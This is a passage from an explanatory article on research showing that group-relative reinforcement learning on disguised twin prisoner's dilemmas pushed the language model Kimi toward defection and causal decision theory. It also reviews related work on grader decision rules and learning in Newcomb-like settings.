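| **Row cooperates, column defects** | −1, 2 | −1, 10 |
| **Row defects, column cooperates** | 2, −1 | 10, −1 |
| **Both defect** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the first version, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises its copy's reward by 2. The second version has the same rewards as the earlier game in which the total reward was largest when one player defected.

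One prompt describes two market stalls that can each hold or slash their prices. Others hide the choice in a small task, such as writing a haiku, where mentioning a river counts as cooperating. The prompts avoid words like "prisoner", "defect" and "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

### Why the grading favours defectors

At each training step, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers graded each answer by the average number of points its act earned against the acts in the other 15 answers. Training then made answers with above-average grades for the group more likely and those with below-average grades less likely.

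Suppose 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect under the first set of points. A cooperator faces 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, so its grade is (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. A defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, so its grade is 24/15, or 1.6. Defectors score above the group's average of 0.75, so training makes defecting more likely.

In every mixed group, a defector's grade is 17/15 higher than a cooperator's. Of this, 1 is what defecting earns over cooperating against the same opponents. The other 2/15 comes from the fact that no answer plays against itself, so a defector faces one more cooperator than a cooperator does. With the second set of points, the gap grows with the number of cooperators, from about 1.7 with one to about 9.1 with 15. The researchers prove that in any prisoner's dilemma, a defector's grade is never lower than a cooperator's in the same group. If all 16 answers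 make the same choice, their grades are equal and Kimi learns nothing from that group.

Training favours defecting, even though all the answers come from the same model and copies do better by cooperating. The comparison within a group shows only the effect of changing one answer while the others stay the same, so training treats the others' cooperation rate as fixed, like the independent learners described earlier. Each training step lowers that rate for all the copies, so with the first set of points the average grade falls.

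In the comments on the post, one of the researchers compared this to a chess program that trains against itself. As the program improves, it can win a smaller share of its games against its own copy, because strong players draw more often. Similarly, the trained Kimi would earn more than the original Kimi against any fixed opponent, even though two trained copies earn less from each other than two original copies did. The researcher added that training on the raw grades, without subtracting the group's average, would push the model in the same direction on average but with more noise.

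### What changed in Kimi

The researchers trained Kimi for 70 steps, until its behaviour settled. A commenter put the average reward at 0.95 before training and 0.001 afterwards. With either set of points, the average reward is at least as high as the cooperation rate, so if these figures are right, Kimi had almost stopped cooperating by the end. The starting figure isn't enough to work out the original cooperation rate, because a few defections raise the average when a lone defector gets 10.

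The researchers published Kimi's reasoning about the market stalls at three points in training. At step 1, Kimi noticed that slashing prices was dominant, but it reasoned that an identical copy would make the same choice, and it held its price. It did the same at step 35. At step 70, it reasoned that its copy would also see that slashing was dominant, and it slashed its price.

Training also changed Kimi's answers about decision theory. The researchers asked it 1,000 times to name the correct theory, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. Its other answers were mostly functional decision theory and close relatives, and only rarely EDT.

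They also used DTBench, which has 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory and classifies each answer as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. After training, 24 answers had moved from EDT only to CDT only, and 2 had moved the other way. The net change of 22 was about 32 percent of the answers that had agreed only with EDT before training.

Of the 24 answers, 3 involved prisoner's dilemmas against copies, 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 involved a stag hunt, and only 3 were abstract. Both answers that moved towards EDT were also abstract. The benchmark therefore shows that the change spread to other kinds of games, but the evidence that Kimi's abstract views changed comes mainly from the open-ended question.

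The change also depended on the wording of the question. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum where CDT is unpopular, recommended irrational behaviour in the same game, Kimi said no all 20 times, both before and after training. In its reasoning, it seemed to persuade itself of the forum's view that cooperating is rational.

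These results come from one training run, although an earlier run with changing prompts gave broadly similar ones. The researchers kept the setting simple to make the effect easy to observe. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Training agents to work together on more complicated tasks may push them towards CDT much more weakly and noisily, but there may also be far more of this training. Developers might easily be able to train the new attitude away, and the researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

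### Would other theories have recommended cooperating?

Several commenters who know functional decision theory (FDT) well thought it would probably recommend defecting in this setting. If so, the training did not simply reward causal reasoning over rival theories. One of these commenters, who prefers FDT to CDT, still found the result unsurprising, because CDT gives a more direct argument for defecting and Kimi probably associates CDT with defection.

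The researchers point out that EDT sometimes recommends defecting here. Kimi's answers are partly random, so two copies have the same probability of cooperating but may still act differently. If a copy knows that this probability is exactly 90 percent, it learns nothing about the other's choice from its own. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 and defecting 1.8, so an agent following EDT defects. If it knows only that the probability is either 0 or 100 percent, it can infer the other's choice from its own, so it cooperates.

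Between these extremes, the correlation *r* between the choices is the variance of the agent's estimate of the probability divided by the variance of a single act. If the agent considers every probability from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, *r* is (1/12)/(1/4), or 1/3. An evidential agent cooperates if *rb* > *c*. With the first set of points, this requires an *r* above 1/2, so the agent defects. With the second set, it requires an *r* above 5/6. Four of the prompts with that set also include a warning that the other player's choice may differ.

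A functional agent would choose a probability of cooperating for all the copies at once. With the first set of points, the best choice is always to cooperate, which gives each copy 1. With the second set, copies that cooperate with probability *x* get 9*x* − 8*x*² each on average, which is highest, at about 2.5, when *x* is 9/16. A functional agent would therefore defect 7/16 of the time, and training would reinforce those defections. The researchers make the same point about a version where a lone defector gets 4 and the best shared policy is to cooperate three-quarters of the time.

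The objection is stronger if the agent wants its answers reinforced rather than wanting points. Training compares each answer with its group's average, so the differences always add up to zero, as one commenter noticed. If all the copies cooperate, or all defect, no answer is reinforced, so a functional agent with this aim gains nothing from joint cooperation. But the prompts describe points, not reinforcement, and an agent that takes them literally should still cooperate under the first set of points.

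Another objection is that the benchmark classifies answers only as fitting EDT or CDT, although Kimi and other recent models mostly favour functional decision theory. One of the benchmark's developers replied that EDT and CDT are better defined. The shift in Kimi's answers from EDT to CDT is therefore evidence of a move towards causal reasoning, but it doesn't show which non-causal theory Kimi moved away from.

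### Changing what the answers earn

The researchers could have kept the same procedure and graded each answer on something other than its own points. They report no such run, but one can calculate whether it would favor cooperation or defection. The table shows how much higher a cooperator's grade would be than a defector's in a large group where a fraction *p* of the answers cooperate.

| Grade based on | Lone defector gets 2 | Lone defector gets 10 |
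|---|---|---|
| **The answer's own points** | −1 | −1 − 8*p* |
| **The pair's total points** | +1 | 9 − 16*p* |
| **Shared points, with kept share *s*** | 2 − 3*s* | 10 − 8*p* − 11*s* |

With the first set of points, a pair gets a total of 2 if both answers cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does. Cooperating therefore adds 1 to the pair's total whatever the other answer does, so training on that total would favour cooperation at any cooperation rate. Sharing points would also favour cooperation at any rate if each answer kept less than 2/3 of its own points, which is also the threshold for two CDT agents playing this game. In groups of 16, no answer plays against itself, so the advantage of cooperating when training on the pair's total is 14/15 instead of 1, and the sharing threshold is about 0.65.

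One of the researchers told a commenter that training on a team's total reward would reinforce mutual cooperation, and that AI companies probably already train groups of subagents this way.

With the second set of points, the incentive is the same as under equal sharing in the earlier game. Training on the pair's total would favour cooperation when Kimi cooperates in fewer than 9/16 of its answers and defection when it cooperates in more, so it would push Kimi towards cooperating 9/16 of the time. Pairs would then get about 5.1 points on average, which is more than the 2 they get from mutual cooperation but much less than the 9 they get when exactly one of them defects.

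Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues study this kind of training, in which identical players share one policy and all receive the same reward, in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022). They call a policy locally optimal if the players can't raise their reward by all making the same small change to it. They prove that when a policy is locally optimal, no player can gain by changing its own policy alone, even by a large amount. For instance, if both copies cooperate with probability 9/16, their expected total is about 5.1, and neither copy can raise it alone because cooperating and defecting give the same expected total.

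Two players can sometimes still do better by changing in different ways. Emmons and colleagues give the example of two identical taxis and two groups of passengers. The taxis get 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they go to the same one. If they share a policy, they can get at most 1.5 on average, by each tossing a coin to choose a group. Kimi's copies face the same difficulty because nothing in their prompts tells them apart. If each prompt said which player was "player 1", training on the pair's total could teach player 1 to defect and player 2 to cooperate, for a total of 9.

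It is harder to predict how such training would affect what Kimi says about decision theory. If the prompts still listed each player's own points, cooperative answers would often rely on the copy making the same choice, so training might make Kimi more sympathetic to non-causal theories. One commenter predicted that better training for groups of agents would have this effect. If the prompts listed the pair's total instead, a CDT agent would also cooperate under the first set of points, and there would be no obvious reason for training to favour one theory over another. Another commenter suggested that a model might simply learn to consider what its developer would want.

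### When the grader's decision rule matters

A grader can also change an agent's choice by estimating rewards differently. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who tries to score each act by how much good it does. The agent may use CDT or EDT to choose an act, and the overseer may use either to estimate its value. Whether the agent's decision theory or the overseer's determines the choice depends on what the overseer can see.

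Oesterheld illustrates this with two versions of Newcomb's problem, both with a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time. In the first, the overseer sees how much money the agent gets and scores the agent on that amount. In the second, the overseer sees only which boxes the agent takes.

| What the overseer sees | Overseer's rule | CDT agent takes | EDT agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The money** | Either | Both boxes | One box |
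| **Only the act** | CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| **Only the act** | EDT | One box | One box |

If the overseer sees how much money the agent gets, it has nothing to estimate, so the agent's choice depends on its own decision theory. If the overseer sees only the act, an evidential overseer scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. A CDT agent then takes one box, because its act causes the score even though it doesn't affect what is in the boxes. A causal overseer scores taking both 1,000 higher than taking one, whatever it thinks the opaque box contains, so even an EDT agent takes both.

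After the agent has taken one box, a causal overseer agrees that the agent has probably won a million and that the best estimate of its winnings is 900,000. But if the overseer uses such estimates as scores, the agent will take one box, which the overseer thinks is a mistake. To get the agent to take both boxes, the overseer has to give scores that it considers inaccurate.

An overseer could use the same method to make CDT agents cooperate with copies. In the running example, an overseer that sees only one player's act and knows that the copy's act will match scores cooperating at 3 and defecting at 1, so a CDT agent cooperates. Oesterheld's proof doesn't cover cases where two choices match only because the same program makes both, since ordinary causal diagrams can't represent them. He expects his results to extend to these cases. Kimi's grader used the acts of both players, so it was more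 like the overseer that sees the money.

Oesterheld concludes that if designers want the overseer's decision rule to determine what the agent does, the overseer has to score each act before seeing the results. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. His model assumes the agent already understands its situation and has settled on a decision rule. He leaves open which rule real learning agents follow.

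### Which rule learning agents come to follow

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) answers part of this question. It studies situations where the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. For example, a self-driving car may do better on any one day by driving carefully, but if other drivers learn that cars of this type are always careful, they may cut in front of them more often.

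Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act the agent still takes is the best one available, given that the agent has that policy. They assume that the agent's estimates become accurate and that the agent eventually almost always takes the act with the highest estimate.

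In the running example, defecting is worth 1 more whatever the copies' cooperation rate, so the only ratifiable policy is always to defect.

In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when both players using it is a Nash equilibrium. The game Hi-Lo has three such policies: always playing High, always playing Low, and playing High a third of the time. Value-based learners that play against copies of themselves can therefore get stuck on Low, just as two CDT agents can.

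This result depends on the agent continuing to try every act. If it stops trying some acts, its estimates for them may stay wrong, and it can settle on any policy that always takes the same act, including cooperation. The same could happen in Kimi's training, because if all 16 answers to a prompt cooperate, training has no defecting answer to reinforce. The researchers chose prompts on which Kimi's initial cooperation rate varied.

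Bell and colleagues give examples of agents that never settle on a policy, because the best act changes whenever the agent becomes more likely to take it. Their theorem doesn't cover the Kimi experiment, because they leave methods that adjust a policy directly, like the one used to train Kimi, to later work. But the comparison within groups pushes towards defection for a similar reason, because it measures the value of each act while the policy stays the same.

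Other learning methods lead copies to cooperate, and Conitzer and Oesterheld cite several that produce behaviour closer to EDT. Some of these assign a value to a whole policy instead of to each act, so the policy gets credit for what its copies do. Commenters on the Kimi post suggested that a developer could do this by making many slightly different versions of a model, having each play only against exact copies of itself, and building on the versions that earned the most. With the first set of points, a version that cooperates 90 percent of the time averages 0.9 points against its copies, and one that cooperates 10 percent of the time averages 0.1. Selection would favour the more cooperative version, even though each act earns the same points as in the Kimi experiment.
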